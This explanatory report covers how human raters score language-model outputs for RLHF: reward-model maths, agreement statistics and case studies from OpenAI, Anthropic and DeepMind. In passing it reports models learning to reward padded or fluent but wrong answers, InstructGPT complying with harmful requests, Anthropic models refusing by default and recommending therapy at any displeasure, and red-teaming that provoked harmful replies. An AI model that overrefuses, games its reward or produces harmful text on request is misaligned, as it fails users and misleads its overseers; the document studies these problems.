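# Human raters in AI training: how contractors score model outputs, and the problems of quality, values and working conditions

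## How a rater's judgement becomes a training signal

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pay people to judge the models' output. These workers are called raters, though job adverts and research papers also use the terms labeler, annotator, tasker or tutor. Raters compare two answers to the same question, score single answers, mark faults, or write better versions. Developers use the judgements to train and test their models.

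Developers rely on human raters because no program can test whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful as reliably as it can check a sum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use raters' judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a rater would score an output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high predicted scores. What the language model learns at this stage depends on what the raters noticed and what their written guidelines prioritised.

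### One task from prompt to score

Most developers keep their guidelines and their raters' scores private. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also trains language models, has released both for a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. The dataset's public page, *HelpSteer 3*, includes one task in full.

In the prompt, a user asks for a JavaScript program that scrambles a line of at most 20 words by reversing the order of the words, reversing the letters within each word, and then inserting the first letter of each word between each pair of letters. Two language models each wrote an answer. Given the input "big cat", the first program prints "ttatc ggigb". It fills every gap with the first letter of the reversed word, but if the user meant the original word, the correct output is "tcacc gbibb". The second program prints "tac gib" because it does both reversals but omits the insertion.

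*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes its raters' guidelines as an appendix. A rater first looks for reasons to skip the task, such as personal data in the prompt or a request for medical advice. If there are none, the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales, explains the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, then picks the better answer and justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. In choosing, the rater gives priority to overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. Length and difficulty of language normally count only when two answers tie on everything else. Raters may use a search engine but not a chatbot.

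The comparison scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and raters cannot choose zero. Three raters gave this pair −1, −3 and −2. The rater who gave −3 praised the first answer as a complete solution that followed the instruction accurately, while the rater who gave −1 thought it needed work but came closer than the second. NVIDIA's researchers collect three to five judgements per task, keep the three closest together, and drop the task if those three span more than two points. These scores span two points, so the researchers kept the task, with an average score of −2.

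The longer comments are less consistent. One rater calls the first program fully correct, and another objects to the letter it inserts. A third wrongly says that it fails to reverse the words or the letters and ignores the 20-word limit. The code contains both reversals and a check that stops the program above 20 words. Each comment opens with a stock phrase that corresponds to a score on the 1–5 helpfulness scale. These scores are 3, 2 and 4 for the first answer and 3, 3 and 3 for the second. The two answers therefore tie at an average of 3, although the direct comparisons put the first clearly ahead. The example doesn't identify the raters, so it is unclear whether the same three people made both sets of judgements. But a developer who trained on the average scores would have no reason to favour either program, while one who trained on the comparisons would favour the first.

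A reviewer normally checks raters' work before it enters the finished dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of this process, for the preceding NVIDIA dataset. Every judgement went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks, and the vendor removed the work of raters whom it distrusted or who repeatedly disagreed with the others. Together, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of the data they had collected. This process treats disagreement with other raters as a sign of poor work, which is reasonable when a rater is careless but much less so when the rater disagrees because only they ran the code.

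### What a rater can record

The usual format for training is the preference comparison, in which a rater judges which of two outputs is better. The main reason, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters mark their preference on a scale. A five-point scale allows a tie, while the eight-point scale that Anthropic used in its early work forces a choice. Before training, developers usually keep only which answer won and discard the difference between "slightly" and "much" better.

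What "better" means depends on the guidelines. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, asked raters to move a slider from 1 to 8 towards the more helpful response, defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters who saw a tie still had to choose 4 or 5. *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from Mercor, a firm that recruits raters for AI developers, instead ranks helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness. Raters must also explain any trade-off, for instance when the more accurate answer is also somewhat harmful. The resulting record takes the same form, "A over B", whether it measures the rater's own taste, as with Lambert's slider, or how the rater applies somebody else's priorities, as with Mercor's ranking.

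On a numerical scale, a rater scores one output at a time. Unlike a comparison, this lets the rater mark both answers as poor, but one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. Wang and colleagues had their HelpSteer2 raters score two answers to the same prompt one after the other, because early trials suggested that raters calibrate their scores better when they can see both answers. Scores can also be converted into comparisons. UltraFeedback paired a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one and treated the first as the winner.

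The yes/no flag is the simplest format. Under the NVIDIA guidelines, raters use some flags to remove a task, such as a request for unsafe content, and others to record a fault in an answer, such as an unwarranted refusal or a contradiction. The thumbs-up button in a chatbot is also a flag, and some training methods use such single marks without comparisons between answers.

A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. Someone lists criteria in advance, often with weights, and a rater or a language model marks each one as met or not, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. A developer can then use the weighted total as a reward. Rubric results are easier to inspect than a single score such as −2, because an entry like "mentions the maximum dose: not met" shows an outsider what was judged. However, a response earns nothing for good qualities that aren't on the list.

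Finally, a rater can rewrite the answer. For part of the NVIDIA dataset, one group of raters wrote comments on an answer, and a separate group edited the answer to follow those comments and summarized their changes. Training can use the rewritten answer as an example to imitate, which directly raises the probability of that text, or as the winner in a comparison with the original. Rewriting takes longer than the other formats, and it puts the rater's prose habits into the data along with the corrections.

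### From comparisons to a reward

To use comparisons in training, a developer has to convert them into numbers. The standard tool comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assigns each answer a hidden score, here called a reward and written r, and makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

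P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, approaches 1 as A's lead grows, and approaches 0 as A falls further behind.

Suppose each rater prefers A to B with probability 0.84. Inverting the formula gives the reward gap as the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.84 / 0.16) = ln(5.25), or about 1.66. These gaps add up, so if raters prefer B to a third answer, C, with the same probability, A's reward exceeds C's by about 3.32. The formula then gives a 96% chance that a rater prefers A to C, even if nobody has compared the two.

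Reducing comparisons to single scores assumes that preferences are stable and consistent. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook that human preferences shift with framing and over time, and that for complex choices they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce a circular preference, but the fitting procedure will still return scores.

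A developer cannot estimate a separate reward for every possible answer, so a neural network computes the reward. The network is usually an existing language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal representation at the end of an answer into one number. The network scores the answer that raters chose and the one they rejected, the formula turns the difference between the scores into the probability that raters prefer the chosen answer, and training adjusts the network to raise that probability. Training minimises the sum of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all pairs. The network therefore changes a lot in response to pairs it ranks wrongly by a wide margin, and very little in response to pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

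If many raters judge a single pair and 84% choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1.66. Real datasets usually hold only one combined verdict per pair. With no dissent recorded, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the gap up without limit. Wang and colleagues therefore made only one pass through their comparisons when training reward models of this type, because further passes are known to overfit. They also left out pairs whose average score was zero.

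The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so the rewards have no fixed zero point. Wang and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for a proof therefore does not mean that the poem is better work. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 reward models avoid this problem because they are trained to predict numerical scores, with a penalty on the squared error, instead of learning from comparisons.

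The last step trains the language model using the reward model's scores. In the HelpSteer3 experiments, the language model wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting version, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what raters saw. Even so, one run collapsed after about 140 steps, and the researchers had to repeat it with a lower learning rate. Raters take no part in this stage, so the language model may write thousands of answers that are judged only by the reward model's prediction of a rater's opinion.

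### Measuring agreement

If raters contradict each other at random, the reward model has little to learn from. The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. If two raters judge independently and each prefers A to B with probability 0.84, they both choose A with probability 0.84 × 0.84 and both choose B with probability 0.16 × 0.16, so they agree about 73% of the time. OpenAI reported roughly this level of agreement for its InstructGPT raters. The same level would result if every comparison had a favourite that each rater picked 84% of the time.

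Percentage agreement flatters raters, since two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. In balanced comparisons, where the stronger answer appears first as often as second, each rater picks the first answer half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. Observed agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

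The correction for chance agreement is much larger when a label is rare. If two raters each flag 5% of outputs as harmful, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of all outputs by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Among 1,000 outputs, each rater flags 50, but only 10 are flagged by both. Nearly all of their agreement comes from the 910 harmless outputs that neither flagged. A company could therefore truthfully report 92% agreement even though its two raters disagreed about 80 of the 90 outputs that at least one of them had flagged as harmful.

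Kappa also depends on the mix of items, even when the raters stay the same, so it is hard to interpret without a description of the items. If the stronger answer always came first, the raters in the earlier example would still agree 73% of the time. But each would now pick the first answer 84% of the time, which would raise chance agreement to 73% and reduce kappa to zero.

For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, goes further and accommodates any number of raters, missing judgements and different kinds of scale:

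α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between judgements of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between judgements drawn at random from the whole dataset. The squared distances between the three scores in the JavaScript task, −1, −3 and −2, are 4, 1 and 1, which average 2. If the squared distance between random pairs of scores averaged 8, a dataset of tasks like this one would have an alpha of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. With many items and two raters who use the labels equally often, alpha nearly equals kappa, so the harm flag would score about 0.16 on either.

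The NVIDIA researchers chose weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 because, with about 1,000 raters, few people had judged the same set of items. This reasoning is a little odd, since alpha tolerates that kind of gap. Filtering matters more than the choice of statistic. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to removing outlying scores and tasks with large disagreements. The figure therefore measures agreement in the data that remained, not how often two raters agreed before filtering.

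### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human judgements in AI data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on such projects. They found that teams often treat agreement as the main sign of quality. They consider this a mistake because raters can share a misunderstanding, for example by misreading an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

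Raters can agree with each other without judging quality well. For example, two raters who always choose the longer answer will agree on every comparison, and if the longer answer comes first in half the pairs, their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) will be 1. A reward model trained on their choices will predict them almost perfectly, and a language model trained with that reward model will learn to pad its answers.

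Adding raters reduces only the errors that raters make independently. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability 0.84, the majority of three picks it 93% of the time. But if all three miss the same false claim because it sounds fluent, the majority misses it too, and thirty raters fooled in the same way would also miss it. In the JavaScript task, all three raters preferred the first answer, and they were probably right. But if the user wanted the original first letter, both programs are wrong and the first is only less bad, which raters can't record in the comparison.

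An agreement figure also does not show why raters differ. The 73% could come from raters who all prefer A but choose B by mistake 16% of the time, or from a population in which 84% firmly prefer A and 16% firmly prefer B. Both situations produce the same percentage agreement and the same reward gap of 1.66, but averaging removes noise in the first and a minority's preference in the second. A researcher can begin to separate them by giving the same rater the same item twice, which ordinary rating programmes rarely report doing. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. Better training may correct errors but cannot resolve real differences of opinion, which a team will erase if it treats every disagreement as carelessness.

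### Who employs raters, and where their ratings still count

Some developers hire raters directly. Many buy the work from a data vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters for several clients, and a vendor may pass part of the job to a subcontractor. The person who writes the guidelines and the person who applies them may work for different companies and never speak. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA used two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, which supplied at least 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Americans made up 57% of the raters for general questions and a quarter of those for code. India and Egypt together supplied more than a third of the code raters.

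A client's instructions may not reach raters as intended. NVIDIA wanted its editors to change only what the written comments called for, but acknowledges that it did not make this clear to its vendor. Some edits came back with unrelated changes. The vendor reworked some of these, and the researchers kept the faulty versions as examples of what an editing model should avoid. In *Writing great instructions*, Mercor advises clients to try a few tasks themselves before they write the workflow down, since inconsistencies almost always turn up once work begins.

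Contract terms also shape the data. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first batches help settle what the client wants, and the client discards a larger share of them than of later ones. The data should visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, which leaves little time to question whether the guidelines were right.

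Human ratings are no longer the only source of the training signal. For mathematics and much programming, developers can reward a model automatically when its answer matches a known solution or its code passes a set of tests. For other tasks, a model grader, a language model that compares outputs or applies a rubric, can replace the rater at much lower cost. But model graders seldom remove the need for human judgement entirely. When Wang and colleagues trained one, they gave it a helpfulness scale taken almost word for word from the human guidelines and penalised it for every point by which its scores differed from the raters' scores.

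In 2026, people still compare and score outputs where no automatic check exists, as with creative writing or tone. Developers also use human judgements to test their graders. Lambert adds that people write new prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. He writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other models. The developers have the figures but have not released them.

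## OpenAI's contractors for summaries and InstructGPT

OpenAI used to describe its rating work far more openly than it does now. In 2020 and 2022, its researchers published two papers that explained how they recruited raters, what they asked them to do and how often the raters agreed. These papers are among the earliest detailed accounts of rating programmes for language models. The 2020 project trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The 2022 project produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed written instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT.

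### Summarizing Reddit posts

In an earlier project, the researchers' raters had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the trained model wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues responded by supervising their raters much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they lacked the time to make all the comparisons themselves. The raters' job was to reproduce the researchers' judgments, so the researchers assessed them by how often they agreed with the researchers.

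Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, tried the task with a handful of raters, discussed the disagreements and drafted guidelines. They recruited the main group through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and two data vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. Recruits did paid practice comparisons, and after some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid raters by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room, and held office hours and occasional video calls. They dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on.

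Before seeing the Reddit post, a rater read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The rater then compared the summaries and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The guidelines listed six qualities, most important first: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. There was no fixed rule for weighing one quality against another, so raters had to learn this through practice and feedback.

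Seven raters split four to three when comparing two summaries of one post. In it, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is about to shop for a wedding dress and fears that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law. The first summary said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all and whether her bridal party could get things done. The second said only that she would probably cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered the first inaccurate, because she never says that she might not try on dresses, and the second accurate but too narrow. The majority chose the first, which has some support in the guidelines because they ranked essence above accuracy, but choosing the second was not obviously a mistake.

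In the main evaluations, two raters agreed 73% of the time, as did a rater and a researcher. On a subset that the researchers had judged more heavily, raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% and 73%, a difference within the margin of error). Agreement between researchers was itself modest, since random choices would agree 50% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person had no preference.

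Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a human. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. A discussion can settle a disagreement because someone points out a missed error or because someone gives way, and the 95% figure doesn't separate the two.

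Where enough raters had judged the same pair, taking the majority view of three also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%. This is close to what independent mistakes would produce. Suppose that every pair has a better summary and that each person, rater or researcher, independently picks it 83% of the time. Two people then agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matches a single researcher about 78% of the time. Even a panel that was always right would match that researcher only 83% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless usually paid for one judgement per pair, to cover more pairs. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in all.

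The researchers also checked some judgements that looked wrong. On news articles, raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary that came with it. This was partly because the opening sentences were longer, but the raters had also noticed real faults in the summaries, which an agreement rate alone could not have revealed. In the 20 cases (out of 143) where raters most strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the summaries omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

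### Choosing raters for InstructGPT

The InstructGPT raters had a much wider job. They judged answers to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, which ranged from requests for stories to questions on sensitive subjects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test in four parts:

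- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent or political material. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
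- Candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a varied team but could not legally hire by demographic group.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but they used their judgement to make the final choice. The summary researchers had agreed with each other slightly less than 75% of the time, though on a different task. A test like this screens out careless people, but also careful people who disagree with OpenAI's researchers about where to draw the line on political or offensive speech.

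Once hired, raters received training, written guidelines and access to a chat room where the researchers answered questions. The researchers revised the guidelines throughout the project, so raters who judged similar answers months apart may have followed different instructions.

For each prompt, a rater tried to infer what the user wanted and skipped the task if the intent was too unclear. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and marked a set of yes/no flags. Some flags covered competence, such as whether the answer invented facts or ignored a stated constraint. Others covered sexual or violent content, harmful advice, insults to a protected group, or an opinion or moral judgement. The rater then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed.

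Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs for comparison from a single reading of the prompt. But the pairs are not independent, and a rater who misunderstands the prompt can spoil all of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. They trained the reward model only on the order of the answers, leaving out ties, and used the scores and flags to describe how the finished models differed.

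### How far the ratings carried over to other people

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. For comparison, the researchers hired a second group from the same vendors. These held-out raters, who supplied no training data and did not take the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

So the raters screened for agreement with the researchers did not agree unusually well with each other. They may have paid attention to finer points, on which people differ, while the unscreened raters relied on plainer cues such as fluency. The unscreened raters may also have seen answers that were easier to tell apart. Either way, their higher agreement rate is no evidence that they did better work.

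Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model had merely learned the habits of particular raters. They divided the training raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they had trained on, about as well as another rater would have, and 69.6% of choices by raters in the unseen group. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance with unseen raters.

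This is decent evidence that the reward model had not overfitted to a few individuals, but weak evidence about anyone outside the pool, because all five groups had passed the same screening test and could ask the same researchers for advice. The held-out raters did not take the test, but they were contractors from the same vendors.

The held-out raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did, which the researchers take as a further sign that the results generalise. But the comparison was rather easy, and people who disagree about politics, religion or manners could all make the same choice. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT began the story. Across the test prompts, raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over the GPT-3 model of the same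 size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet studied broader groups of users, or prompts on which people disagree about what the model should do.

### Helpfulness first, then harmlessness

A rater sometimes has to choose between an answer that does what the user asked and one that is safer or more accurate. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those raters used to assess the finished model.

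The researchers did not put harmlessness first when training InstructGPT because a model that does so has to refuse some requests, and which ones it should refuse depends on the product it runs in. Such a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. The researchers left decisions about refusals for later work. As a result, InstructGPT usually complied with harmful instructions, and when a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

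The evaluation guidelines let raters depart from the usual ranking and prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This test gives raters something concrete to imagine, but it also brings in the manners of a commercial help desk, where a blunt or opinionated answer would be out of place even if the user wanted one.

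Early in the project, raters also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this flag because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. For example, a toxic sentence from a chatbot may hurt its reader, but a developer can use the same sentence to train a toxicity filter. The researchers replaced the flag with narrower ones, such as one for violent content, that raters can judge from the text alone. These narrower flags cover only part of what people mean by harm.

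Instructions to raters could also have unintended effects on the model. The researchers had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities, including that the cannonball would knock the pumpkin to the ground. The researchers suspect that raters had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If so, the raters had followed the guidelines, and closer agreement among them would have made the problem worse.

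### Whose preferences the models learned

OpenAI surveyed the raters in both projects, but few replied. Of the 21 respondents in the summaries project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Of the 19 in the InstructGPT project, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. These figures may not represent all the raters, because 22% of 19 is only about four people and those who didn't reply may have differed from those who did.

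The InstructGPT raters who answered a survey about the work were content with it. About 90% agreed that the pay was fair, and none disagreed. The survey was anonymous and voluntary, but the people who gave them the work ran it. The researchers thanked their raters by name in the paper.

Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the preferences of its contractors, and they don't claim that it captured human values in general. In their account, the guidelines and being paid for the work shaped the contractors' preferences. The model also learned the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the guidelines and decided edge cases in the chat room. Customers influenced it too, because their prompts determined what it practised on, and most of those customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Raters could not see where an answer would appear or ask customers what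 they had meant.

To save money, the researchers gave most comparisons to a single contractor, which made it hard to notice when groups of raters differed. A minority view looked the same in the data as a common one or a mistake. The researchers concede that following the average rater may be wrong in some cases. If a text mainly affects a minority group, for instance, a developer may want to give that group's raters more weight.

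### Whether agreement makes better training data

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve their reward model for summaries by leaving out raters with poor agreement rates, but this did not help. Judgements that raters had made with low confidence were also still worth including. These results suggest that disagreement between raters was not mostly noise.

Two Google researchers, Gooding and Mansoor (2023), used the same data to study how agreement among raters affects reward models in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They took pairs that several raters had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had the pairs with the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels similar to the full dataset's, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested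 all four models on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

Their examples suggest why. Raters split evenly, 11 to 11, between two similar summaries of a post about a road trip, so recording either as the winner would have taught the model almost nothing. For another post, all 22 rejected the same garbled summary, a result that can teach the model only that garbled text is bad. Pairs between these extremes have differences that are visible but not obvious.

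The mixed set gave better results on some measures but not all. Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores for news summaries with experts' scores, using a rank correlation on which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The model trained on mixed agreement did better than the one trained on high agreement at judging whether a summary selected the important content (0.74 against 0.51) and whether it was well organised (0.54 against 0.35). It did much worse at judging whether a summary was faithful to the article's facts (0.35 against 0.75). A developer mainly worried about invented facts might reasonably prefer the pairs on which raters agreed.

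Gooding and Mansoor then used the reward models to train a small summarizing model, and the mixed set again performed best. They measured this with ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues had found ROUGE to be a worse guide to human preferences than a reward model. The random sample also had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to choose the best mixture, though it does provide evidence against keeping only unanimous pairs. It doesn't show what to do when raters disagree over values, because a disagreement about two road-trip summaries is mostly a sign that the summaries are equally good.

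### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has released much less about the raters behind its later models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) checked the public documentation of six families of language models for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired its raters and which goal took priority when goals conflicted. It found no new information on either point for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later models. The GPT-4 documentation briefly describes the same ranking process and mentions further comparisons, but not how many.

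OpenAI publishes rules for how it wants its models to behave, and the first version appeared in 2024. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, including a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the order. Hard safety limits outrank anything a user or developer asks for, so a model should refuse to help build a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. A user can get a humorous insult by asking for one, despite a default against abuse, but can override the default of truthfulness only with an explicit instruction. The InstructGPT raters applied a different order to the training data, putting helpfulness to the user first.

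Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to these rules, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company also takes public feedback. But OpenAI says the document describes intended behaviour, not its training methods, so readers cannot tell from it what guidelines raters receive.

A test that OpenAI released alongside that explanation shows one place where human judgement remains. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts, each with a short rubric, that cover the text-related parts of the rules. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, as the InstructGPT raters did, and an answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. By this measure GPT-4o followed the rules 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, though Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts do not reflect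 how often each situation arises in real use.

At an earlier stage, people helped check the rubrics by labelling sample answers as compliant or not. The researchers tested whether grading with each rubric gave the same verdict. When it did not, someone reviewed the case to see whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. Guo and Wolfe do not report who supplied the labels or how often the labellers agreed with each other.

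## Anthropic's open instructions and DeepMind's written rules

For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers. That same year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let raters decide largely for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked raters whether a chatbot named Sparrow had broken a particular written rule.

### Anthropic's two tasks

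In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because they wanted to test a training method rather than define the words. They thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into a formula.

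Raters held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn the model produced two replies, and the conversation continued from the one the rater picked. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with any job that involved only text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as abuse or help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. For training, the other reply counted as the better one. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

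The two goals often conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Because the tasks were separate, the researchers weighed help against harm when they decided how much of each kind of data to use. If they had asked only which reply was better, each rater would have had to make that trade-off privately.

To find raters, Bai and colleagues invited US workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They assessed only the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. The best joined a core group of about 30, roughly half of whom came from Upwork. They banned a few people for very poor work but removed nobody for disagreeing with the researchers or with other raters.

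Anthropic aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage. Upwork raters earned an hourly rate, while Mechanical Turk workers earned a fee per task, which encouraged quick conversations. The Mechanical Turk half of the core group supplied 80–85% of its comparisons in a typical week. Of the 28 core raters who answered an anonymous survey, 19 were white, 20 had a college degree and none was over 54. Of the 115 respondents from a wider group of Mechanical Turk workers, who mainly did red-teaming, 94 were white.

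The instructions were less open than the researchers' summary suggests. Longer guidelines gave raters worked examples. In one, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The guidelines told raters never to reward a reply that invented a price of $317. The best reply stated that the model had no live information, then gave a rough estimate. The guidelines also said that the assistant should be polite, refuse highly inappropriate requests and not claim to have a family. The researchers talked to the core group daily on Slack, including about difficult cases. Raters still did not always follow the guidelines. They often preferred replies with dead links, although the researchers had warned them that the model made up web addresses.

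### Why Anthropic did not filter by agreement

Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 pairs of replies and found agreement on about 63%, compared with roughly 73% in OpenAI's projects. Corrected for chance, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.26 and 0.46. The researchers called the agreement poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

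They had hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They had also tried to check quality by measuring agreement between raters, without success. When raters reviewed each other's conversations, those who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two sophisticated replies. Filtering by agreement would therefore have removed some of the raters who had the most demanding conversations.

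The alternative was to select people by their writing, on the guess that good writers also judge well. The researchers' own data give this guess little support. The raters who did well as reviewers were a poor match for those whose conversations the researchers admired.

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Random disagreement between raters probably cancelled out over many comparisons, but shared mistakes would not have. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections far higher than a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The researchers had written both replies, so they were unlike the model's training data, but raters who reward dead links could easily teach a model this preference.

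The design of the red-teaming task caused a bigger problem. Because raters kept picking the more harmful reply, the conversations got steadily worse, and the data had almost no examples of good replies later in them. Models learned that refusing was enough. At one stage they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They had tried asking raters to pick the least harmful reply, but some found this confusing while trying to provoke harm.

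### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's researchers thought that broad words such as "harmful" were the difficulty. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided good behaviour into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. They included:

- "Do not make statements which are threatening."
- "Do not offer financial advice", although general questions about investment were allowed.
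- "Do not build a relationship to the user."
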